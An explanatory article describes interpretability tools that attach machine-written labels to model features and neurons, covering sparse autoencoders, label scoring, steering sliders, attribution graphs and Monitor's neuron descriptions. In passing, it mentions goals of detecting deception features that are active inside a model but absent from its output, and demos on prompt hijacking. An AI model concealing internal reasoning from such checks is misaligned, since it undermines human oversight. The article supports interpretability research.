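# Neuronpedia, Monitor and Ember: interactive tools built on machine-written feature labels

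## How a feature inside a language model gets a label on a screen

Neuronpedia, Monitor and Ember are interactive tools for looking inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The inside of a model is only numbers, so the tools show users short phrases instead, such as "terms related to scoring or assessment systems". Each phrase labels one small part of the model, which the user can turn up or down to see how the model's answers change. A second language model wrote the phrases, and people can check only a small share of them by hand, since Neuronpedia alone offers a search across 50 million entries. Users are therefore trusting a chain of automatic steps, and knowing those steps helps them judge how far to trust the phrases.

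### Activations, neurons and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The list for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty labels, used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google in which each list has 3,584 numbers.

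The single neuron is the obvious place to start looking for meaning in a language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate units in a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that works on each token separately, and counts it as active when its value is above zero. Most neurons do not stand for one concept, so understanding a model takes more than labeling its neurons one by one. A neuron might be active on legal clauses, recipes and closing brackets, which have no clear connection. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

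The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons' values, because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. Course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University compare roughly 100,000 neurons per layer with millions of concepts. To measure how strongly a concept is present, one takes the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

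A toy case shows why the crowding works. Suppose an activation has only two numbers but must hold three concepts, A, B and C, and the model spaces their directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5. A rule that ignores negative values then leaves only A. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5, which understates them. The arrangement therefore causes little error as long as the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs. A neuron in such a model is one axis of the space, and it is active for the many concepts whose directions point partly along it.

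### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, somebody has to find the directions. The most common instrument is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train separately on the activations of one layer. It has two lines of mathematics:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of 3,584 numbers in the Gemma case. The encoder multiplies it by a table of weights, W_enc, and adds an offset, b_enc. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The result, f, is a much longer list, with 16,384 entries in the version that Kim and colleagues used. Each entry gives the strength of one feature on that token. The decoder uses the features to build x_hat, a reconstruction of the activation.

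Training has two conflicting aims, which are to keep x_hat close to x and to keep nearly all of f at zero. In the SAEs labelled in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), fewer than 60 features were active on any one token. Limiting the network to a few dozen entries at a time is meant to give each entry a single clear role.

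Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, a list of 3,584 numbers written w below. The rebuilt activation is the offset plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

Dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. The researcher picks the size before training starts, so the number of features reflects that choice rather than a discovery about the model. The choice can also cause one concept to be spread over several features. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily, such as two that each cover half of the vocabulary of mathematics.

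The two equations don't involve words, so when training ends, a feature has a number, a direction and a record of where it is active, but no name.

### The origin of machine-written labels

The practice of having a language model write the labels goes back to OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, had it predict the neuron's activations, and compared its predictions with the actual activations.

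They did this for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly. It also named a limit that still applies, which is that the method describes when a neuron is active but not what effect that activity has. A neuron that is active on full stops could help the model produce a capital letter next or help it track the number of sentences, and the explanation would be the same in either case.

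Both models in this experiment are long out of date, and most researchers have moved from neurons to SAE features, though Transluce, which built Monitor, stayed with neurons. But Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* still uses OpenAI's 2023 method, with newer models, and labels from it still appear on the site's feature pages in 2026.

### From text to label

Feature 9,207 in a dictionary of 16,384 is an invented example that illustrates the modern pipeline. It is active when a text describes something happening later than planned.

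The first step is to collect examples of text in which each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues ran their models over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where every feature was active. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30 per cent of the features in an average layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15 per cent were never active. Feature 9,207 is active 3,000 times. It is strongest on "cancelled" and "delayed" in sentences about trains and buses, and weaker on a late parcel or a postponed football match.

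The next step is to choose which of the 3,000 examples to give the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. The choice of examples can change the label a good deal. In one of their cases, the strongest examples alone produced a label about buffers, things that separate or shield, while examples from the whole range of activation strengths produced a label that also covered "buff" and Buffy, the television character. The wider sample isn't always better. For another feature, the strongest examples showed a plain pattern of food and leftovers, but the mixed sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles.

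Paulo and colleagues give the explainer examples with double angle brackets around the active tokens and a list of activation strengths after each example. In the prompt, they ask for a short description of what the examples have in common and allow the explainer to ignore uninformative ones.

Another method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, gives the explainer 24 tokens around the feature's strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The label also depends on which model acts as the explainer. Using this method on the same feature of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". Both labels can be traced to the displayed example, which contained the word "non-consecutively" in a sentence about a study population.

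Suppose the researchers send the explainer only the strongest examples for feature 9,207. The explainer gets 40 snippets about trains and buses and produces the label "delays and cancellations in public transport", which is reasonable but too narrow.

### From label to score

A scorer, again a language model, now grades the label by using it to predict where the feature is active. Three methods are common.

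In simulation, the scorer reads the label and a text and predicts how active the feature is on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

In detection, the scorer receives the label and a batch of whole snippets, and outputs 1 for each snippet where it predicts the feature is active and 0 for the rest. The score measures how well these outputs separate activating snippets from the others.

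In fuzzing, the scorer reads snippets with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. The score measures how well the scorer tells correct markings from false ones.

Implementations with the same name differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, uses a simulation prompt that calls for one number per text instead of one per token.

Detection and fuzzing are worth running together because they catch different faults. Paulo and colleagues report that a feature labeled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could identify a marked "is" as a linking verb, but it had trouble judging whole snippets because linking verbs are so common and the label didn't describe the contexts in which this feature was active.

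The arithmetic behind a score is simple. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score takes ten snippets from each of ten bands of activation strength, adds 100 snippets on which the feature is inactive and in which the markers fall on random tokens, and averages two success rates:

score = (share of active cases the scorer accepts + share of inactive cases it rejects) / 2

A scorer that accepts every case gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so a score of 0.5 indicates a useless label. Say that for feature 9,207 the scorer accepts 88 of the 100 active cases and rejects 94 of the 100 inactive ones. The score is then (0.88 + 0.94)/2 = 0.91. The 12 active cases it missed are mostly the parcels and the postponed matches, but the score doesn't show that. Measurements of how well such scores reflect a label's accuracy have given mixed results.

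Grading also costs more than writing. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters as explainer, Paulo and colleagues put the price of labels at $200 per million features. Their estimates for scoring, with 100 snippets per feature and a Llama model of the same size, are far higher:

| Method | Estimated cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
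| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 |

Even detection, the cheapest of these, costs about thirty times as much as the labels themselves. This may be partly why many labels have no score. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide mentions scores for only some explanations, and one feature page from September 2026 shows the label "references to steering mechanisms" with the note "No Scores".

### From database to screen

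A database stores the label, its score if it has one, the activating examples and the feature's statistics under an identifier made of the model, the SAE and the feature's number. On Neuronpedia, each feature has a page that shows its label, its activating examples and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Users can also type a sentence on the page to see where the feature is active.

A feature's page on Neuronpedia can show several labels. Feature 164 in one dictionary for layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has three: "terms related to scoring or assessment systems" from GPT-4o mini, "'score' or 'scores'" from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and "score of or on" from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first suggests that the feature tracks an idea and the second that it tracks a word, yet both fit the same evidence. For this dictionary, that evidence came from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million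 tokens in total.

Labels also affect which features users find. One way to search Neuronpedia is by the meaning of the label text, so users will tend to miss a feature they are looking for if its label is misleading.

Someone who types "late trains" into that search finds feature 9,207 near the top of the results. Its page shows the label "delays and cancellations in public transport", a score of 91 out of 100, and a column of snippets about railways. The score and snippets support the label, and the user opens the steering panel.

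### The slider

Steering changes the model's activations while it writes. The formula is

h' = h + c·w

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, w is the feature's direction and h' is the activation that the model carries forward. The coefficient c is the number on the slider. At zero nothing changes. A positive c pushes every activation towards the feature's direction, a negative c pushes it away, and the size of c sets how far. In Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide this is the default method, and the site prints the ordinary reply and the steered reply side by side.

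The formula follows from the decoder, which only multiplies and adds, so raising one feature's strength by c changes the rebuilt activation by exactly c·w. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes steering as changing the feature's value, decoding, and replacing the original activation with the result. Adding c·w directly to h makes the same change without introducing the SAE's errors in rebuilding everything else.

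With a negative setting, the formula subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature was active, so it can push the model well past the point where the feature is absent. Neuronpedia offers two alternatives. One multiplies only the part of the activation that lies along w, so a setting of zero removes that part exactly. The other limits how far the activation can go in that direction.

The right steering strength c is hard to guess. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* notes that the intended behaviour does not appear if c is too small, and the model's performance collapses if it is too large. In an article on steering a Llama model, an engineer writing as dlouapre found that the best strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activations, and that the usable range around it was narrow.

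The user of feature 9,207 sets the slider to 40 and asks for two sentences about a Saturday in town. The ordinary reply mentions a market and a coffee. The steered reply mentions a concert that starts an hour late and a parcel that never comes, but no train. The slider worked as designed, but it adjusted w, which represented lateness in general. The words "public transport" in the label only helped the user choose a slider and had no part in the computation. The mismatch in this invented example is mild, and researchers have had to test separately whether real labels predict the effects of real sliders.

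Neuronpedia, created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, lets anyone search, inspect and steer labelled features of dozens of open models, in a browser or from code. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, built Monitor to let users see which labelled neurons contributed most to a single answer from a Llama model, and adjust those neurons. Ember, from the company Goodfire, let software developers change a model's features directly from their own programs until Goodfire withdrew the public interface in February 2026. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* recommends this approach for cases where prompts don't work well enough.

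## Neuronpedia: a public reference for researchers

Johnny Lin argues for Neuronpedia as a way for research groups to share engineering work. Before a group can study a model's features, it needs a trained dictionary, a server running the model, activations for millions of tokens, labels, and a way to browse them. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that introduced the site to SAE researchers, says that producing and storing feature pages is difficult even for a model as small as GPT-2, and predicts that the engineering will get harder as researchers train more SAEs on larger models. If one organisation does this work and gives away the results, other groups can start with their research question.

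Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, ties this to AI safety. He writes that nobody has solved interpretability and that there is no benefit in assuming advanced AI will turn out friendly by itself. He argues that faster research gives people a better chance of aligning powerful models in time, and that raising the probability of a good outcome by even 0.01 per cent would save many lives in expectation. That argument would support almost any safety project. The narrower claim that free hosting gets researchers to results sooner is more useful, and the papers that have used the site offer some evidence on it.

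### From a game to a research platform

Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI's labelling project. It soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players wrote neuron labels and a language model scored them. Lin hoped to use the results to train models to label neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

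Volunteers in the game could often write labels that helped an automatic scorer predict activations better than the best machine labels of 2023 did. But GPT-4's scores were mostly poor and so were easy to beat, and a higher score does not prove that a label is right.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. He turned the site into a platform for people studying SAEs, with guidance from the SAE researcher Joseph Bloom. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reports that the site then had more than 600,000 feature pages, and describes their GPT-3.5 Turbo labels as "not currently amazing". In March 2024 the site opened an API, which lets other programs request its data and functions. Neuronpedia describes it as the world's first API for interpretability.

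Neuronpedia's code became open source in March 2025, after the team paused most new features for two months to prepare it. Researchers can now run a private copy with their own models, reuse individual parts, or load one another's data. Lin's reason was that collaborations benefited everyone but did not scale, because each one had to wait for his small team's engineering time. With the code open, outside researchers could write the technical parts themselves. Neuronpedia's donors include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic, which is also one of the site's main research partners.

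At the time of that release, the site held data on 11 models, with over 60 million features and similar objects, over 50 million labels and more than 3 billion recorded activations. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced another 64 million features for ten versions of Google's Gemma 3. Unless the team has removed older data, the total is now above 120 million. The homepage's figure of 50 million searchable entries is therefore either out of date or covers only part of the collection.

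Nearly all of this concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model such as Claude, a visitor can see only what the developer has published, for example a set of graphs that Anthropic made for Claude Haiku 3.5.

### What users do on the site

A feature page shows the label alongside evidence that doesn't depend on it. One page from Neuronpedia has two labels, both about mentions of neurons in scientific or brain-related text. It also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes most, led by "neuron" at 1.12 and "neurons" at 1.07, with "circuitry" further down. The activation density is 0.032 per cent, so the feature is active on about one token in 3,100. A user could work out the subject from these figures and the activating examples alone.

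For one Gemma 3 dictionary, Neuronpedia collected activations on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, compared with 4.7 million for the Gemma 2 dictionary described earlier. More text gives a rare feature more chances to activate, though the explainer still receives only a small selection of it.

Users who distrust a label can generate another on the page by choosing a method and a model. The team also replaces labels in bulk. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new labels for many Gemma 2 features, written with an explainer prompt designed for newer reasoning models. Two papers that cite the same feature a year apart may therefore quote different labels.

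Sometimes the standard explainers fail on a whole model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe adding a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The standard explainers produced labels like "snippets of code", which fit every neuron in the model and so didn't distinguish between them. The team wrote an explainer for Python, which produced labels as specific as "for loop and its iterable".

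Neuronpedia has two kinds of search, which depend on labels to very different degrees. One searches the label text, and users can limit it to one model or dictionary. If a sarcasm feature is labeled "exclamation marks", searching for "sarcasm" this way won't put it near the top.

The other search runs text through the model. The user enters a sarcastic remark, and the site ranks features by how active they are on it. This search can find the sarcasm feature whatever its label, but the user still has to recognise it in a list of short labels and might pass over it if its label is about exclamation marks. The search also returns features that respond to other things in the remark, such as its topic or punctuation, so users often need to try several contrasting sentences to tell which features respond to sarcasm.

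Steering needs only the feature's number and a strength, so a script can steer through the API without reading any label.

### Attribution graphs

While a feature page shows one feature across many texts, an attribution graph shows how many features combined on a single text to produce a particular next token. Anthropic developed the method for making these graphs and released code for it on 29 May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partially revealing the steps a model took to reach its output, and names Neuronpedia as the host of the interactive version.

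*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, to explain a model's computation. An SAE rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward block from the block's input. It also does this through a small number of active features, so those features can stand in for a step of the model's computation.

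The program runs the prompt and then holds fixed the parts of the model that would otherwise make the sums nonlinear, chiefly the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. With those fixed, the input to any feature t is a plain sum over the earlier features and prompt tokens s:

input to t = constant + Σ a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of s, and w(s→t) is how strongly s feeds t. Each product a_s · w(s→t) is the weight of one arrow in the graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives +6 from a "Dallas" feature, +1 from a "state" feature and −2 from a third, with a constant of zero. Its input is 5, and the graph has three arrows with those weights. The weights are exact, given the fixed parts. Some earlier methods had to switch off features one at a time, which is slow, and others only estimated the effects.

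The program starts from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to make up 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It traces the arrows backwards and then removes the weakest nodes and connections so that a person can read the result.

The method has two known gaps. Because it holds attention patterns fixed, a graph often misses the features that made the model attend to one word rather than another. Transcoders also reproduce the model's computation imperfectly, so the graph includes "error nodes" for the difference. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may leave out an important mechanism. In November 2025, Neuronpedia began displaying scores for how much of a graph's influence runs through features rather than errors. In April 2026, it added graphs that include attention for one small Qwen model, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

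Users can click a node to see its label, activating examples and strongest connections. They can also pin important nodes and merge similar ones into a named group, called a supernode. Labels save more time here than anywhere else on the site, because a graph can contain hundreds of nodes and users don't open them all.

The site's older labels suited this task badly because they described the tokens on which a feature was active, and many features late in a model are better described by the next token they promote. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a feature that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled "citation numbers", although the next token in every activating example was the number 8. Lin built the *np_max-act-logits* method for such cases. It also shows the explainer a list of these next tokens, and the label became "say 8". For another feature, the old method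 produced a description that mixed places, political words and code, while the new one used the promoted tokens to produce the label "cities".

Neuronpedia made these the default labels in its graphs for the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Lin warned that the method might miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts, although he hadn't found a case of this. He chose his examples to highlight the improvement and published no error rate.

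Since August 2025, users have been able to test their interpretation of a graph by steering inside it. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". He guesses from the graph that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the request for a capital to reach Austin. Steering down the "capital" group changes the answer to Texas. Steering down the "Texas" group changes it to Albany, the capital of New York, and adding a California feature changes it to Sacramento.

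Albany is the most informative of these answers because the model still named a state capital, which suggests that the features in the "Texas" group represented which state it was and little else. Lin calls the results strong evidence but not proof, which seems right for a single prompt that worked well. The test also shows how steering can help a user avoid being misled by a bad label. Steering acts on the features themselves, so a badly named group would probably have given a puzzling answer.

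Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the launch. The API had also reached a record 100,000 calls in one day. Both figures come from the site itself, and neither is a count of users, since a single script can make thousands of calls.

### What researchers have used it for

Published papers are a better guide to the site's value. Several describe exactly what they used from it, and few of those relied much on the labels.

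The labels mattered most in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), which uses steering to produce texts for causal experiments. The researchers first used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to rank the features that best predicted the concept they wanted to vary. They then looked up each feature's label on Neuronpedia and picked by hand those that fitted the concept. A wrong label could have led them to steer with the wrong feature, though the probe had already limited the choice to features that predicted the concept in their data.

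*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) traces related features from layer to layer. For the theme of research methodology, it starts from six features in layers 12 to 24 with Neuronpedia labels such as "references to experiments and experimental protocols". Steering worked best in layer 5, using features found by tracing from those six.

Other researchers used the site but generated their own labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), on how AI agents choose tools, generates labels from activating examples and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares how language models and people anchor abstract concepts. It links to Neuronpedia pages so that readers can inspect some of its features. But the site covered only four layers of the model, and the features that correlated best were often in other layers,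 so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write labels from their own data.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses SAE features to predict activity in small regions of the brain. In one part of the analysis, one feature appeared in the predictions for 156 of the 160 regions. The paper names Neuronpedia as a resource for looking up the texts that most activate such features, and notes that these texts often, but not always, reveal a feature's meaning.

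*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports 100 experiments on Gemma 2 9B, run through Neuronpedia's API. For each one, the researchers drew a feature at random from about 131,000 and a steering strength between −100 and 100, so they didn't need labels to choose features. Without the site, they would have had to host the model and the dictionaries themselves.

Labels haven't removed the work of reading graphs either. Giuseppe Birardi's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups a graph's nodes and names the groups automatically to reduce this work. The groups can be loaded back into Neuronpedia's interface, where the graphs for prompts about American state capitals scored 0.54 and 0.83 on the site's two measures of how fully features account for the output. In August 2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* still described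 annotating features as the labour-intensive step and proposed another way to automate it.

Seven papers are a small sample, but they are better evidence for Lin's case for shared infrastructure than for the reliability of the labels. The researchers relied on hosted models, stored activations and steering, but most checked, replaced or ignored the site's labels. The scores shown beside some labels offer limited reassurance, since *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in evaluation data, including Neuronpedia's stored runs.

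### Text without a stored label: natural language autoencoders

In 2026 Neuronpedia added tools that produce words without using a dictionary of labelled features. The most ambitious is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic developed and Neuronpedia launched in May.

An NLA is a pair of models. The activation verbalizer writes a text about a single activation, and the activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The closer the result is to the original, the better the text has preserved the activation's content. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe the training as mostly unsupervised, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions for the models to copy.

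On the site, users can chat with Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B, select a token, and get a description of the model's activation at that token, generated on request. Ready-made examples cover deception, planning and attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions. Users can also edit the model's reply, such as by changing "cat" to "dog", and see how the description changes. Through the API, a user can request 120 explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens.

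Lin and Chanin warned in their announcement that NLAs can confabulate, producing explanations that are wrong. The same warning appears on the tool's own page, Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). False details can survive because the reconstructor can still rebuild the activation well if the rest of the text carries enough information. Users also have less to check an NLA text against, since it describes one activation in one conversation, whereas a feature label has a column of activating examples beside it. Lin and Chanin asked readers to contribute reliable benchmarks that aren't easy to game, which suggests that they knew of none.

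Lin and Chanin also tried NLAs on SAE features. A feature's direction has as many numbers as an activation, so they gave the verbalizer the direction instead. The output was passable for some features, and sometimes matched both the activating examples and the existing label. They called the trial "super unscientific", gave no success rate, and said they didn't know why it sometimes worked.

They still had reason to be interested in the verbalizer, which is cheaper to run than a frontier model and avoids many arbitrary choices, such as how to word the prompt and which examples to select.

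The team then did the reverse and used NLAs to score ordinary labels. All three methods use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To compare texts, they first convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

| Method | What it compares | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| *nla_reconstructor* | The feature's direction and the activation rebuilt from the label | Score almost always very bad |
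| *nla_verbalizer* | The label and the verbalizer's text for the feature | Works okay |
| *nla_verbalizer_last* | The label and the last paragraph of that text | Works slightly better |

The last method depends on these NLAs writing three paragraphs, with the final one about the token itself, which a differently trained NLA might not do. A more serious problem is that both of the methods that worked only measure whether two machine-written texts agree. They never compare either one with the texts on which the feature is active, so a label and a verbalizer that make the same mistake would get a high score.

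In June, Lin and Chanin (2026) reported in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that a contributor, Francesco Zaffino, had taken the idea further by altering the feature's direction to look more like an ordinary activation, which made the explanations less prone to random quirks. He had also used one model's NLA to explain another model's features.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tests a related approach more formally and compares its labels with Neuronpedia's. For a feature whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's was "forever". For one that was strongest on "lively", Neuronpedia's was "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and the verbalizer's was "lively atmosphere". The new labels are closer to the evidence in these cases, but the paper selected the cases to illustrate differences, so they can't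 show which method is more accurate overall.

### The Jacobian lens and a faster engine

In July Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens, another method from Anthropic, which shows words that a model seems to be working with but hasn't written. For example, a Qwen model correctly answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without writing out any steps. Neuronpedia's lens page lists "spiders" as the top word inside the model.

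The words come from the model's own vocabulary. *jspace-lenses*, an independent replication, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

h is the activation at some layer, and h_final is the activation at the last layer. J is a matrix that describes how a small change in h would, on average, change h_final at that token and later ones. The replication estimated J from 1,000 prompts. Multiplying h by J translates it into the terms of the last layer, and norm rescales the result. W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The lens doesn't use an explainer, so it can't inherit an explainer's mistakes. But each entry is a single token, so an idea without its own token can appear only through related words.

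The logit lens, an older method, reads a middle layer as if it were the last. It is equivalent to the new lens with J replaced by the identity matrix, which changes nothing. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* calls the new lens a straightforward upgrade, and notes that it finds what a model represents but reveals little about how the model computed it. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the results did not replicate on that model, even though its author had checked the code's derivatives to within one part in a million. GPT-2 is small and dates from 2019, so this is weak evidence about current models. Neuronpedia also noticed that it was easy to steer smaller models too hard when using the lens to swap one concept for another. By 10 July, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

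All these tools need the site to read and change activations while a model generates text, which general-purpose software does slowly. On 31 August, Lin released interp-engine, which now runs the site's lenses, NLAs, graphs and steering (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). It can read or alter a model at 34 standard points in any architecture. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of the widely used Transformers library on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open model. In a side-by-side demonstration of the Jacobian lens, the engine finished about seven times faster with the same outputs. Both figures come from Lin's own tests, though he published the scripts for checking the engine's accuracy. The speed lets Neuronpedia host larger models and raise its usage limits, and other groups can run the engine on their own hardware.

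The October 2026 entry on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists an improved Jacobian lens and an interface study with the MIT Media Lab. The November entry announces 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, a return to the neurons the site started with in 2023. It also announces the addition of ICA Lens, which uses the statistical pattern of a model's activations to look for meaningful directions. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* says this method doesn't require training another dictionary.

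## Transluce's Monitor: explaining a single answer

Transluce released Monitor in October 2024 for one model, Meta's small, open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Monitor users start with an answer the model has just given and look for the parts of the model that produced it, whereas Neuronpedia users usually start with a feature or a concept.

Transluce's founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, wrote in the letter that introduced it that nobody can read the megabytes of numbers in a model's activations, and that current methods need a lot of manual work from researchers. They want AI systems to read the numbers, label and sort what they find, and explain it to a person. They argue that such tools should improve along with the models they study as computing power grows.

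The founders also argue that outsiders should have good tools for checking AI models, ones that anyone can test, because AI companies have a commercial interest in finding their own models safe. They hope users will eventually be able to search for cases where features related to deception are active inside a model but absent from its output.

The argument from scale depends on how accurate the AI-written explanations are, and Monitor users rely on two layers of these explanations: the labels and the summaries of those labels.

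### A label for every neuron

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama's feed-forward blocks, 14,336 in each of 32 layers. They chose neurons over SAE features because neurons come with the model, while SAE features require training a dictionary first. But many neurons are polysemantic, so one short label may cover only part of what a neuron responds to.

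A neuron in this model can have a negative activation as well as a positive one:

activation = SiLU(w1·z) · (w2·z)

Here z is the input to the feed-forward block, and w1 and w2 are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so Choi and colleagues gave each neuron two labels, one for each sign. One neuron's activation was strongly positive on texts about the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers, and strongly negative on texts about Portland and Puget Sound.

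Transluce collected the examples that activated each neuron most strongly from a large set of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They had an explainer model, GPT-4o mini, write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, then scored the labels and fine-tuned the explainer on the best ones. The fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative activations, and the best-scoring label for each sign went into the database.

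Candidate labels for the same neuron can have very different scores. For one neuron in the last layer, a label about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues later trained an explainer with only 8 billion parameters to imitate the database labels. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but it needed scarce GPU time, so the database uses GPT-4o mini's labels.

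Transluce scored the labels by simulation on 25 new texts per neuron and sign, 20 with strong activations and five chosen at random. To make this cheaper, they fine-tuned a small Llama model to run the simulations. Scoring then cost $5,174, about a third of the $15,951 they spent on writing the labels.

### The comparison with a human expert

To judge the quality of the labels, Choi and colleagues compared them with labels written by a person. Four people wrote trial labels, and the one whose labels consistently scored highest, an author of the study, then labelled 100 randomly chosen neurons. This person saw the same activating examples as the explainer and could revise a label after seeing its score. The work took six hours, with an average of 3.6 minutes and three attempts per neuron.

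| Scorer | Average for machine labels | Average for human labels | Neurons on which the machine label scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Ordinary Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The scores come from texts that were not used to choose the labels. The fine-tuned scorer was trained on machine-written labels, so it might be biased towards their style. The second row uses an ordinary scorer without that training, and the machine-written labels still scored higher, though by a smaller margin.

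The machine had 25 attempts at each neuron and the person had about three, which explains some of the difference, because the best score rises with more attempts. The comparison supports the claim that the machine's labels do as well on this test as those of a skilled person working quickly. It doesn't show that people would find the labels accurate. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned scorer can learn links between labels and activations that make no sense to people.

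Choi and colleagues wrote Monitor's labels from each neuron's strongest activations and scored them mostly on strong activations too. When a user asks what caused an answer, Monitor shows the neurons with the highest attribution for it. Choi and colleagues observed that such neurons can have activations below the range used for labelling, where the label may not describe what the neuron is responding to.

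### From an answer to a group of neurons

A Monitor user chats with Llama, selects part of the conversation, and gets a list of labelled neurons. The list can be in order of activation, which shows what was most active, or of attribution, which estimates what contributed most to a chosen output token. A common way to estimate attribution is:

attribution ≈ activation × change in the token's score per unit of activation

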